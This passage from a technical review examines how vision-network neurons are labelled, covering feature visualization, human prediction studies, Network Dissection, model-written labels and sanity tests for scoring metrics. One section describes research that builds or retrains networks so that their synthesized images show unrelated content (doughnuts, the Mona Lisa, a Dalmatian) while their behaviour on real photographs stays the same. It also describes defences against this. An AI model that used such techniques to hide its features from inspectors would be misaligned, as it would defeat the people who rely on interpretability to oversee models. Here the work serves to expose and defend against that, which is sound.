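A common choice for R is the difference between neighbouring pixels, which is large for noise. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* points out that both also discourage edges. Suppose R is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. On the step 0 0 0 10 10, the filter (−1, 0, +1) has a peak response of 10, and R is 100. On the ramp 0 2.5 5 7.5 10, the peak is only 5, but R is 25. With λ = 0.08, the step scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the ramp scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the procedure would favour the ramp. A soft border in a synthesized image may therefore come from the penalty rather than the neuron.

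A gentler constraint is to move the image randomly before each step, shifting it by a few pixels, rotating it slightly and changing its size. Noise that excites the neuron only when exactly aligned with the filters then loses its effect, so the process favors patterns that survive small movements. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. They also described the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, rescaled so that low and high frequencies had equal energy. This doesn't change which images score highest, but it changes the path of the search and therefore which local maximum it reaches.

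MACO, a later method, fixes the strength of every wave at the value found in typical images and adjusts only where the waves line up. The researcher therefore sets the overall balance of coarse and fine detail, so the picture's overall sharpness is not evidence about the neuron. The strongest restraint is a second network that has learned to generate realistic pictures. Its images look best, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator. The older restraints remain in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies them to learned combinations of neurons.

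### Looking for another preferred stimulus

One synthesized image shows one peak, and a neuron may have several. To look for others, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesized several images at once and added a diversity term that rewards them for differing. For each image they computed how strongly every pair of filters in a layer fires in the same places:

G_ij = Σ a_i(p) · a_j(p), summed over all positions p

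The table of these values describes the image's texture regardless of where things are in it. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between the tables of each pair of images, so it rises as the textures become less alike.

For neuron 4a:143, the ordinary procedure produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better label. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly fit this label, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Other neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of ball, or to both animal faces and car bodies. However, because the term pushes the images to differ, it can add things unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes, so a second pattern is only a hypothesis to test.

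### The argument from cause

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue for preferring these images to photographs because optimization separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. A photograph of a clock shows hands whether or not the neuron responds to them, but in an image that began as noise, hands can appear only if pixels arranged like hands raise the activation. If a neuron's top photographs all show clocks but its synthesized images show bare arcs, the clock label is probably wrong.

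The penalties and any generator also shape the image, which weakens the argument. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) add in *VITAL* that the usual objective does nothing to discourage irrelevant features. They give the example of a neuron for a bird's beak, which tends to be active in the same photographs as features such as grass.

Another reply is that the image may explain only part of the neuron's behavior, even though everything in it raises the activation. The image shows what drives the neuron to an extreme, but the neuron's activation is almost never that high. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, note that a feature which brings a neuron to 70 percent of its maximum may never appear in such images, which would then show only one of the causes of the neuron's activation.

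### What people learn from the images

Borowski and her co-authors measured how much the images help people predict a neuron's behaviour. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and nine that produced very low activation. The reference images were either synthesized or photographs from ImageNet. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the neuron more strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

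In an experiment with 10 participants, accuracy was 82 percent with synthesized images and 92 percent with photographs, and correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, participants were close to chance. A further experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 72 against 91 percent. With only one strongly activating image as a reference, accuracy was 64 percent for synthesized images and 73 percent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on neurons favoured in publications than on random ones. They did better with photographs in most layers, including early ones whose images show stripes, colours and textures.

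These results show that synthesized images are informative, but that photographs are more useful for this task. The task favors photographs, though. If the reference photographs show clocks and one of the two new ones is a clock, a participant can answer correctly without noticing the curves. Borowski and colleagues responded to the complaint that photographs had an unfair advantage by saying that people mainly want to explain how neurons behave on natural pictures. That is a fair answer if the aim is prediction, but it doesn't settle whether synthesized images are better at revealing what causes a neuron to activate.

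Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task to test that in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy that they thought activated the neuron more. Someone who knew what drives the neuron should be able to tell which square had covered it. Each condition had 50 online workers, and the two lead researchers also did the task as experts.

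| Reference images | Online workers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthesized images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthesized images raised the workers' accuracy by seven points over having no references, but ordinary photographs raised it just as much, so synthesized images did not show their supposed advantage in revealing causes. Rules that ignore the neuron did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered gave 63 percent accuracy, as did always choosing the copy whose hidden patch had varied less in brightness and colour.

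This test is less informative for edge neurons. The square covers about 16 percent of a picture of InceptionV1's input size, while a first-layer neuron takes input from patches 7 pixels wide and may fire all over the picture. A plain square also has four straight borders, so covering an edge can create new ones. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of a fixed size limits how precisely the test can isolate a cause.

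### Newer networks and an automatic score

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 neurons from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about a million pictures to 400 million. InceptionV1 was the smallest and oldest, yet no other network was easier to interpret, and the newest designs were somewhat harder. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 percent for every network. Photographs beat synthesized images in every network where the researchers tried both, even in one trained to resist adversarial examples, whose synthesized images were unusually helpful.

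The researchers then made the task slightly harder in two networks by having people choose between pictures from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very ends of its range. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthesized images. This directly supports the complaint about extremes, since the reference images helped people recognize a neuron's strongest cases but hardly anything just below them. The study left out the first convolutional layers, whose filters can be inspected directly, so it did not test the simplest edge neurons.

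Human testing is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand neurons would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two pictures look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a picture q and a set of reference images E. The program computes

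Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

where E⁺ holds the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. It then turns the difference between Δ for the strongly activating picture and Δ for the weakly activating one into a probability of answering correctly, and averages this over 20 trials per neuron.

The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 for single neurons, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that is possible given the noise in the human answers. The researchers also used it to choose 42 neurons they predicted would be easy and 42 they predicted would be hard in each of two networks, before any person had seen them. Tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. When the researchers scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, InceptionV1 ranked first. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. In one network, scores rose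 steeply during the first pass through the training pictures and then declined, perhaps because simple detectors for colours and shapes gave way to more complex ones.

By default, the score uses photographs. It measures whether a neuron's extreme pictures look alike, not whether its label is correct. A curve neuron whose top pictures are all clocks could score very well, and people would still name it wrongly. The same caution applies to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which computes how clear a neuron's example images look and reports that its measures often outperform human participants.

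### Building a network that misleads

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a neuron's synthesized image could have nothing to do with its normal behaviour. They showed that it could by building such a neuron. They began with a neuron F in InceptionV1's last layer that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image, including the noisy early stages. Three further neurons combine these signals. With a very large constant k, the arrangement amounts to

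B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 1,000, a photograph of a feather with F = 30, D = 2 and E = 1 gives B = 0 and C = 30, so A outputs 30, the same as the feather neuron. During synthesis E is 0, which shuts off C and leaves A equal to D. Following the gradient then produces a feature visualization of a doughnut, even though A acts as a feather neuron on photographs.

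Geirhos and his co-authors repeated this for the whole last layer and could shuffle the synthesized images among the neurons or make them show the Mona Lisa. The share of ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. The small loss came from errors by the classifier, which was right 99.49 percent of the time. They needed no classifier in another network, ResNet-50, because synthesized images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than photographs do. They added components that stay at zero for natural activations and activate only above that range. All 512 neurons in one layer then produced nearly the same image, and accuracy did not change.

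Nobody suspects InceptionV1 of containing such a trap, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the scenario may rarely be plausible, but they used it to devise a test for ordinary networks. The trap sends photographs and synthesized images along different paths, so they checked whether an unaltered InceptionV1 does the same. For each of the 1,000 categories, they recorded the activations in every layer for photographs and for the image synthesized to excite that category's output neuron. They compared activations by rank correlation and rescaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs from the same category and 0 meant as similar as photographs from different categories.

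The similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where a synthesized cat image was no more like a cat photograph than a pizza photograph was. It rose only in the last third. This is good evidence that images made for output neurons do not show how the network processes photographs before the output layer. It is much weaker evidence about early edge neurons, because the test used only images made for the last layer, and an edge neuron has at most a few layers beneath it where the network could process synthesized images and photographs differently.

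### What two extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a neuron's extremes can predict its other activations. Suppose a researcher knows exactly which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. Guessing the midpoint for a new image will be wrong by at most half the range, and for neural networks in general, no other way of using the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. The researcher can't even be sure whether the new image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom. The result still holds for functions that are convex, that only ever rise, or that consist of linear pieces, and for a plain weighted sum of two or more inputs, which is what a first-layer neuron computes before ReLU.

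This can happen with two neurons that each take two pixels as input, left and right. Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (light). Neuron P computes 5 − 5 × left + right, and neuron Q computes 1 − left + 5 × right.

| Left pixel, right pixel | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, light | 6 | 6 |
| Light, dark | 0 | 0 |
| Dark, dark | 5 | 1 |
| Light, light | 1 | 5 |

Both neurons respond most to the same image, a clean edge from dark to light, and they also share the image they respond to least. But P fires almost as strongly when the whole image is dark, and Q when the whole image is light, so "edge detector" is a poor label for either.

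The theorem concerns guarantees and doesn't estimate how often real neurons resemble P and Q. The 82 percent accuracy in the 2020 experiment shows that the images help with some predictions. A restraint on the synthesized image can also reveal more than the extremes alone. If the procedure penalizes squared distance from mid-grey, each pixel in the best image for a weighted sum differs from mid-grey in proportion to its weight, so P's image would have a very dark left pixel and a faintly light right one. If a function changes only slowly between similar images, the extremes allow some reliable prediction. Both inferences require the researcher to know something about the neuron beforehand. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesized images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs too.

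### Retraining a network to change its images

An inspector could find the extra parts in Geirhos's networks by examining the architecture, but later attacks don't change the architecture. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) retrained networks to change activations along the path from noise to a chosen picture, while a second training goal kept activations on real pictures close to their old values. In one ResNet-50, the images synthesized for the wolf spider output neuron came to show the eyes and fur pattern of a Dalmatian. The neuron still separated wolf spiders from other pictures, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 percent. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) also used retraining, and changed both the neurons' synthesized images and which neurons appeared to matter in a group of connected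 neurons.

As a defence, Bareeva and her co-authors propose looking at the photographs that activate the neuron most. They measured the overlap between the top 100 before and after the attack, dividing the number of pictures in both lists by the number in either. For the wolf spider neuron this was 0.56, or about 72 shared pictures, and only one Dalmatian appeared, although it ranked first. In another network, where they had disguised a feature for assault rifles as a penguin, the overlap was 0.84 and the top 100 contained no penguins. The check works because the attack is designed to preserve the network's behaviour on photographs. It would not work against the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), which retrains a network to change its top photographs. Bareeva and colleagues also warn that the check needs labelled test pictures and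 may fail on unfamiliar ones.

In other recent work, Görgün and colleagues adjust the image until activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as for real pictures that excite the neuron, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. They give more weight to the earlier activations that contribute to the neuron's own. Repeated patterns become rarer because real pictures seldom repeat so much, and people found the results easier to understand. Because the method starts from the crops that most activate the neuron, it also picks up some of their biases.

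*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling many images instead of optimizing one to maximize the neuron's activation. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) is the neuron's activation on it, the method draws images with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(βs(x)), where β sets how strongly activation counts. Suppose 90 percent of natural images produce an activation of 0, 9 percent produce 100 and 1 percent produce 300. With β = 0.01, these shares become about 67, 18 and 15 percent. Strong activations become much more common, but moderate ones still appear, which partly addresses the complaint that maximizing activation shows only extreme cases. The method still needs a generative model to supply natural images, so it can be hard to tell which features of the images are due to the neuron and which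 to the model.

### When the synthesized image shows an edge

Suppose the synthesized images for an early neuron show an upright border from dark to light, whatever noise the optimization starts from. This is evidence that such a pattern is enough to drive the neuron, even without a roof or lamp post in the image. The images also show the border's orientation and which side should be dark. They don't measure reliability or coverage, because they don't show how often the neuron responds to edges or to anything else in photographs. They can count against the label's purity but do little to support it. If the diversity term produces a blob of colour that also drives the neuron, the neuron does more than detect edges. Finding no such image is weak support for purity, because P and Q would pass as edge neurons even after a long search for other peaks.

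The high-low frequency neurons described earlier respond where fine texture meets a smooth surface. A strong penalty on fine detail during synthesis could remove the texture and leave something like an ordinary edge, so the researcher should repeat the synthesis with weaker penalties and see whether the texture returns. It also helps to compare the neuron's activation on the synthesized image with its activation on a plain edge of the same orientation and contrast. If the synthesized image reaches 900 and the plain edge only 300, something else in the image accounts for much of the response, and "edge" describes only part of what the neuron prefers.

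## Scoring a label against annotated images

Someone who labels a neuron by looking at a few images both chooses the label and judges how well it fits. A program can do the judging if annotators have already marked where things such as fences, grass and cats appear in a large set of photographs. It scores each candidate label by comparing the places where the neuron fires with the places where the labelled thing appears. The score can account for fences that don't activate the neuron, which a display of top images leaves out.

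### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that most later work builds on. Its dataset, Broden, merges five annotated collections and has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures, and most of the others apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

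The scoring takes four steps for each neuron:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture, filling the gaps by interpolation, and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, add up over all pictures the pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, and divide by the pixels that are one or the other.

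IoU = (active and labelled) / (active or labelled)

This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). It is 1 if the active region and the concept match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, and Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the pictures contain a million pixels in all. The threshold then leaves 5,000 active pixels, and the program might find these overlaps:

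| Concept | Labelled pixels | Labelled and active | Reliability | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 250,000 | 4,000 | 80% | 1.6% | 4,000 / 251,000 = 0.016 |
| Fence | 20,000 | 3,000 | 60% | 15% | 3,000 / 22,000 = 0.136 |
| Gate | 1,000 | 600 | 12% | 60% | 600 / 5,400 = 0.111 |

"Building" has the highest reliability because buildings are common, and "gate" has the highest coverage because gates are rare. The neuron is labelled "fence" because IoU is low when either reliability or coverage is low.

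A cut-off of 0.04 allows weak matches. The neuron in the example would count as a gate detector if "fence" were not on the list, even though 88 percent of its active pixels are outside gates. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which was their main interest. By this count, the random mixtures of AlexNet neurons described earlier had detectors for 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the neurons themselves, although the mixtures preserved all the layer's information.

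To check the labels, the researchers showed workers 15 pictures with a neuron's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only neurons that people had already labelled consistently. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71 percent of the program's labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, where edge filters are most common, they accepted 37 percent of the program's labels and 82 percent of the human ones. The program did worst in the first layer because Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the neurons there.

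### When the right concept is missing

None of Broden's six kinds of label is a shape, a line or an edge. Bau and colleagues warn that a neuron that matches a concept missing from the dataset will not score well. It may still score well enough on another concept to get a wrong label. For one neuron in the fourth layer of a scene-recognition network, the human label was "horizontal lines" and the program's was "crosswalk". A crosswalk consists of parallel lines, so someone checking "crosswalk" against the neuron's top pictures might well have accepted it.

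In 2020, researchers who sorted the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into groups ran into the same problem. Network Dissection had matched many neurons in layer 3b with objects that such an early layer could hardly recognise, when the neurons looked like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes. It labelled neuron 372 a cat detector, but the researchers thought the neuron was detecting whiskers that point left.

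A neuron that responds to whiskers can easily be labelled a cat neuron. Suppose again that 5,000 pixels are active, that cats cover 10,000 pixels, and that 800 active pixels lie on cats. The IoU is 800 / 14,200, or 0.056, which is above the cut-off even though 84 percent of the active pixels are not on cats. Adding a whisker label to the dataset would only partly help, because Broden merges labels that differ only in words such as "left" and "top". This merging loses important information about edge neurons, which often differ mainly in the direction of the edge they detect.

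### Combining concepts

One remedy is to combine the available concepts into a better label. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, joined Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with single concepts, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, adds one concept to each, and repeats. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

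Longer labels fit neuron 106 better. Its best single concept, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05, which rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula included volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated things.

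The formula for another neuron was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three tend to have vertical rails, and Mu and Andreas took the neuron to be detecting those, but Broden has no label for them. A reader has to notice what the three have in common, and the formula would miss railings in any other setting. A single missing concept can therefore make a neuron that detects one simple thing look as if it detects three unrelated things.

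The formulas also describe only the top 0.5 percent of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco therefore divided each neuron's activations into ranges and searched for a formula for each range. A search that keeps only ten formulas at a time can also miss the best one, so *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses a search that is certain to find it. Neither method can use a concept that is missing from the annotations. All these methods also need images with outlined regions, and they mainly suit convolutional neurons, as *CoSy* (2024) notes of the original two.

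### Labels written by models

Other methods do without a fixed list of concepts. MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, writes a phrase for each neuron. To train it, they showed people the 15 pictures that most activated each of about 20,000 neurons, with the active regions marked, and collected three descriptions per neuron. MILAN then chooses the description d with the highest value of

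log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

Here E is the neuron's set of 15 pictures, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron. The second term penalizes phrases that fit almost everything. For example, if "edges" has p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.08, while "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" has p(d | E) = 0.08 and p(d) = 0.0001, then "edges" scores −1.80 and the longer phrase scores −0.68. MILAN would choose the longer phrase, although people are slightly less likely to use it for that neuron. MILAN did produce that phrase for one neuron.

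On networks left out of its training, MILAN's labels were closer to human descriptions than Network Dissection's were. On a measure of similarity in meaning, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN also made some odd mistakes, such as giving the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron for brass instruments, and it sometimes described the background instead of the marked region. People described each neuron from the same 15 pictures that MILAN used, so agreement with their descriptions is not evidence about the neuron's weaker activations.

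CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to find which of 20,000 common English words best fit the pictures that activate a neuron. Describe-and-Dissect has one model caption the most active crops and a language model summarise the captions. It then generates pictures from the candidate labels and keeps the label whose pictures activate the neuron most. MAIA lets a language model run experiments on a neuron. The model can look at the neuron's top pictures, generate new ones, edit them and measure the activations before it chooses a description.

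This last approach comes closest to testing causes, but it is resource-intensive. *AnyBottle* (2026) treats MAIA as impractical for thousands of units and practical only once a handful remain. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that all these methods, including MAIA, focus on strongly activating images and ignore the possibility that a neuron has no well-defined function. A model asked to describe such a neuron will still nearly always produce a description.

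### Testing the scores

The choice of score matters more when there are so many ways to produce a label, and papers have used different scores, often without explanation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that 19 existing evaluation methods fit one framework. Each method starts from two lists with one entry per input, which may be a whole picture, a pixel or a word. One list holds the neuron's activations, and the other records whether the labelled concept is present. A metric then turns the two lists into one number. The methods differ in the metric, the inputs, the size of each input and the source of the concept labels, which may be annotators, another model or the prompts used to generate pictures.

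They treat the neuron's firing as the ground truth and the label as a prediction of it. Their "recall" is therefore the share of inputs that make the neuron fire that also contain the concept, called reliability here. Their "precision" is the share of inputs containing the concept that make the neuron fire, called coverage here. Papers that treat the neuron as a classifier of the concept use the two words the other way round. The common practice of asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top pictures measures only reliability.

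They illustrate the problem with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three, so the correct label is "pet".

| Label | Reliability (their recall) | Coverage (their precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same reliability, because everything the neuron fires on is both. "Pet" also has the same coverage as "dog" and "cat", because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Only IoU is higher for "pet", the correct label, than for the other three.

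From this example, Oikarinen and his co-authors derived two tests that damage the best available label for a neuron. The missing-labels test makes the label too narrow by deleting the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it. The extra-labels test makes the label too broad by adding the concept to random inputs until twice as many have it. A sound metric should give the damaged label a lower score. They required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of neurons.

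If a neuron fires on exactly the 10 pictures out of 10,000 that contain its concept, the missing-labels test leaves the label on 5 of them. Reliability falls from 1 to 0.5, but coverage stays at 1 because the neuron fires on all five. The extra-labels test raises the number of labelled pictures to 20, so coverage falls to 0.5 and reliability stays at 1. IoU falls to 0.5 in both tests. Plain accuracy, the share of pictures on which neuron and label agree, falls only to 0.9995 in the first test, because the other 9,990 pictures have neither the concept nor any activation. That drop is too small to count. Most of the failures happen this way, with rare concepts, and many neurons fire rarely.

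They applied the tests to idealised neurons and to real units in vision and language models. These are some of the results for the real ones:

| Metric | Neurons whose score fell with missing labels | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 99% | 0% |
| Coverage | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC, asking whether the label predicts firing | 95% | 59% |
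| AUC, asking whether firing predicts the label | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 metrics tested passed: IoU, F1, AUPRC, correlation and cosine similarity. F1 is the harmonic mean of reliability and coverage. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC summarises how reliability and coverage trade off as the threshold changes. Correlation measures how closely the neuron's activations and the presence of the concept rise and fall together, without using a threshold. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages, which makes it sensitive to the neuron's average activation. Correlation failed when it was computed on a sample of half top pictures and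 half random ones, a common way to save money, because so many top pictures make it behave like reliability.

A second experiment used neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 0.81, and reliability 0.67. Coverage scored 0.80, almost as high as IoU, even though it had failed the missing-labels test. This is probably because few of the candidate labels were slightly too narrow, which is the kind of mistake that coverage fails to detect.

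The tests are a minimum requirement. Random additions to a label are artificial, since real labels go wrong in meaningful ways, but a version that replaced each concept with a real broader category gave almost the same results. All 18 metrics compare two lists, so even a perfect score would not show that the concept causes the neuron to fire.

### The best systems of 2025 and 2026

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used human raters and correlation to compare five labelling methods. They tested 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, a newer design that does not rely on convolution. Having people check every picture for every label would have cost about $108,000. They cut the cost to $720 by showing raters mainly the pictures that matter most for the correlation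 and correcting for that choice afterwards.

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT, which picks from the dataset's own categories | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations, the highest-scoring method, is the weighted-sum method of Oikarinen and Weng from the section on top images, restricted to a single concept. The same research group chose the metric and developed the two highest-scoring methods, but it also developed the lowest-scoring one. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. The methods based on language models produced some very accurate descriptions but also some overly specific ones, and their quality varied more from neuron to neuron. MAIA cost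 $65 to run on the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 on the other 100, and its first attempt produced no description for about 30 of the 200.

Even the best of these correlations, 0.195, means that the label accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Raters' mistakes, which affected about 13 percent of their answers in a pilot, explain part of this. When a program judged the pictures instead, Linear Explanations reached 0.24 in ResNet-50 and 0.30 in the transformer. With about two concepts per neuron, it reached 0.35 in the transformer, which is still only 12 percent of the variation. The neurons were in late layers, where they are hard to describe in a word or two, and the researchers note that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers.

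*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system that looks much better on a different metric. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another concept, for ten rounds. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the winning label for a quarter of the neurons was not on the starting list.

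Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. This AUC is the probability that a generated picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. At 0.95, about 5 percent of photographs activate the neuron more than a typical picture of the concept does. That would be 2,500 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 per category, so a neuron with this AUC could still respond mostly to other things.

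Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that this metric fails the sanity tests, and they also computed correlations. LINE averaged 0.047, Describe-and-Dissect 0.041 and CLIP-Dissect 0.024. LINE is still ahead, but correlations this low give no reason to think the problem is nearly solved. They can't be compared with the crowd study's correlations, because the two papers report automatic scores of 0.03 and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect on the same layer of ResNet-50.

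LINE's most persuasive evidence comes from edited photographs. When an image editor removed the volcano or the steam train from a picture, the activation of the neuron labelled with that object fell almost to zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or altered something else, so a person has to check each result.

Generated pictures have a further weakness as a source of concept labels, because the random photographs they are compared with are counted as lacking the concept, though some contain it. One way around this, suggested in the sanity-test paper, is to have people judge reliability on the top photographs, measure coverage on generated pictures, and combine the two into an F1 score.

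### Scoring the label "edge"

Most of this work concerns late layers and objects, but the choice of metric matters at least as much for edges. In the opening section's example, 950 of 1,000 crops contain an edge of some kind. Suppose a neuron fires on 50 crops, all of which have an edge.

| Label | Crops that fit | Fitting crops on which the neuron fires | Reliability | Coverage | IoU | Correlation |
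|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 950 | 50 | 100% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Vertical edge | 200 | 48 | 96% | 24% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Vertical edge through the middle, dark on the left | 60 | 45 | 90% | 75% | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Reliability ranks the three labels in exactly the wrong order. "Edge" gets a perfect score because it excludes almost nothing. IoU and correlation both rank the longest label first, and it is the most informative about when the neuron fires.

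Even so, the original settings of Network Dissection would prevent a concept that covers a large part of the pictures from having a high IoU, because they mark only 0.5 percent of positions as active. If edges cover 30 percent of all pixels and every active pixel lies on one, the IoU is 0.5 / 30, or 0.017, which is below the cut-off of 0.04. No concept that covers more than 12.5 percent of the pixels can pass, however well it describes the neuron. Correlation avoids this particular problem because it needs no threshold.

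Generated pictures are even less suitable. LINE generates them with prompts for "a realistic photo of" the concept, and a realistic photo of a vertical edge will contain many other things. The ordinary photographs in the comparison also contain many vertical edges, so a correct label could get an AUC close to 0.5, the value expected by chance.

Annotated photographs could still be useful if a program added the missing edge labels, just as a program produced Broden's colour labels. It could mark each edge's orientation and darker side, once someone had decided how sharp a change must be to count as an edge. The annotators' outlines already show where object boundaries are. A researcher could then score a neuron against both the edges and the object boundaries, and look closely at places where the two differ, such as a painted stripe on a road or a grey cat against a grey wall. If the neuron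 fires at the stripe and not along the cat's outline, "edge" is a better label than "object boundary".

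## Testing neurons with drawn stimuli

Vertical edges in photographs nearly always appear with other features. A lamp post has vertical edges but is also a line, and the edges of a door frame come with a change of colour and texture. If a neuron fires at both, a researcher can't tell from the photographs which of these features it responds to. With drawn stimuli, the researcher can change one property, such as orientation, while keeping brightness, position and sharpness the same, or compare rival patterns that are otherwise alike. Hubel and Wiesel worked this way with spots and slits of light, and Olah and colleagues describe drawn examples and tuning curves as classic methods from visual neuroscience.

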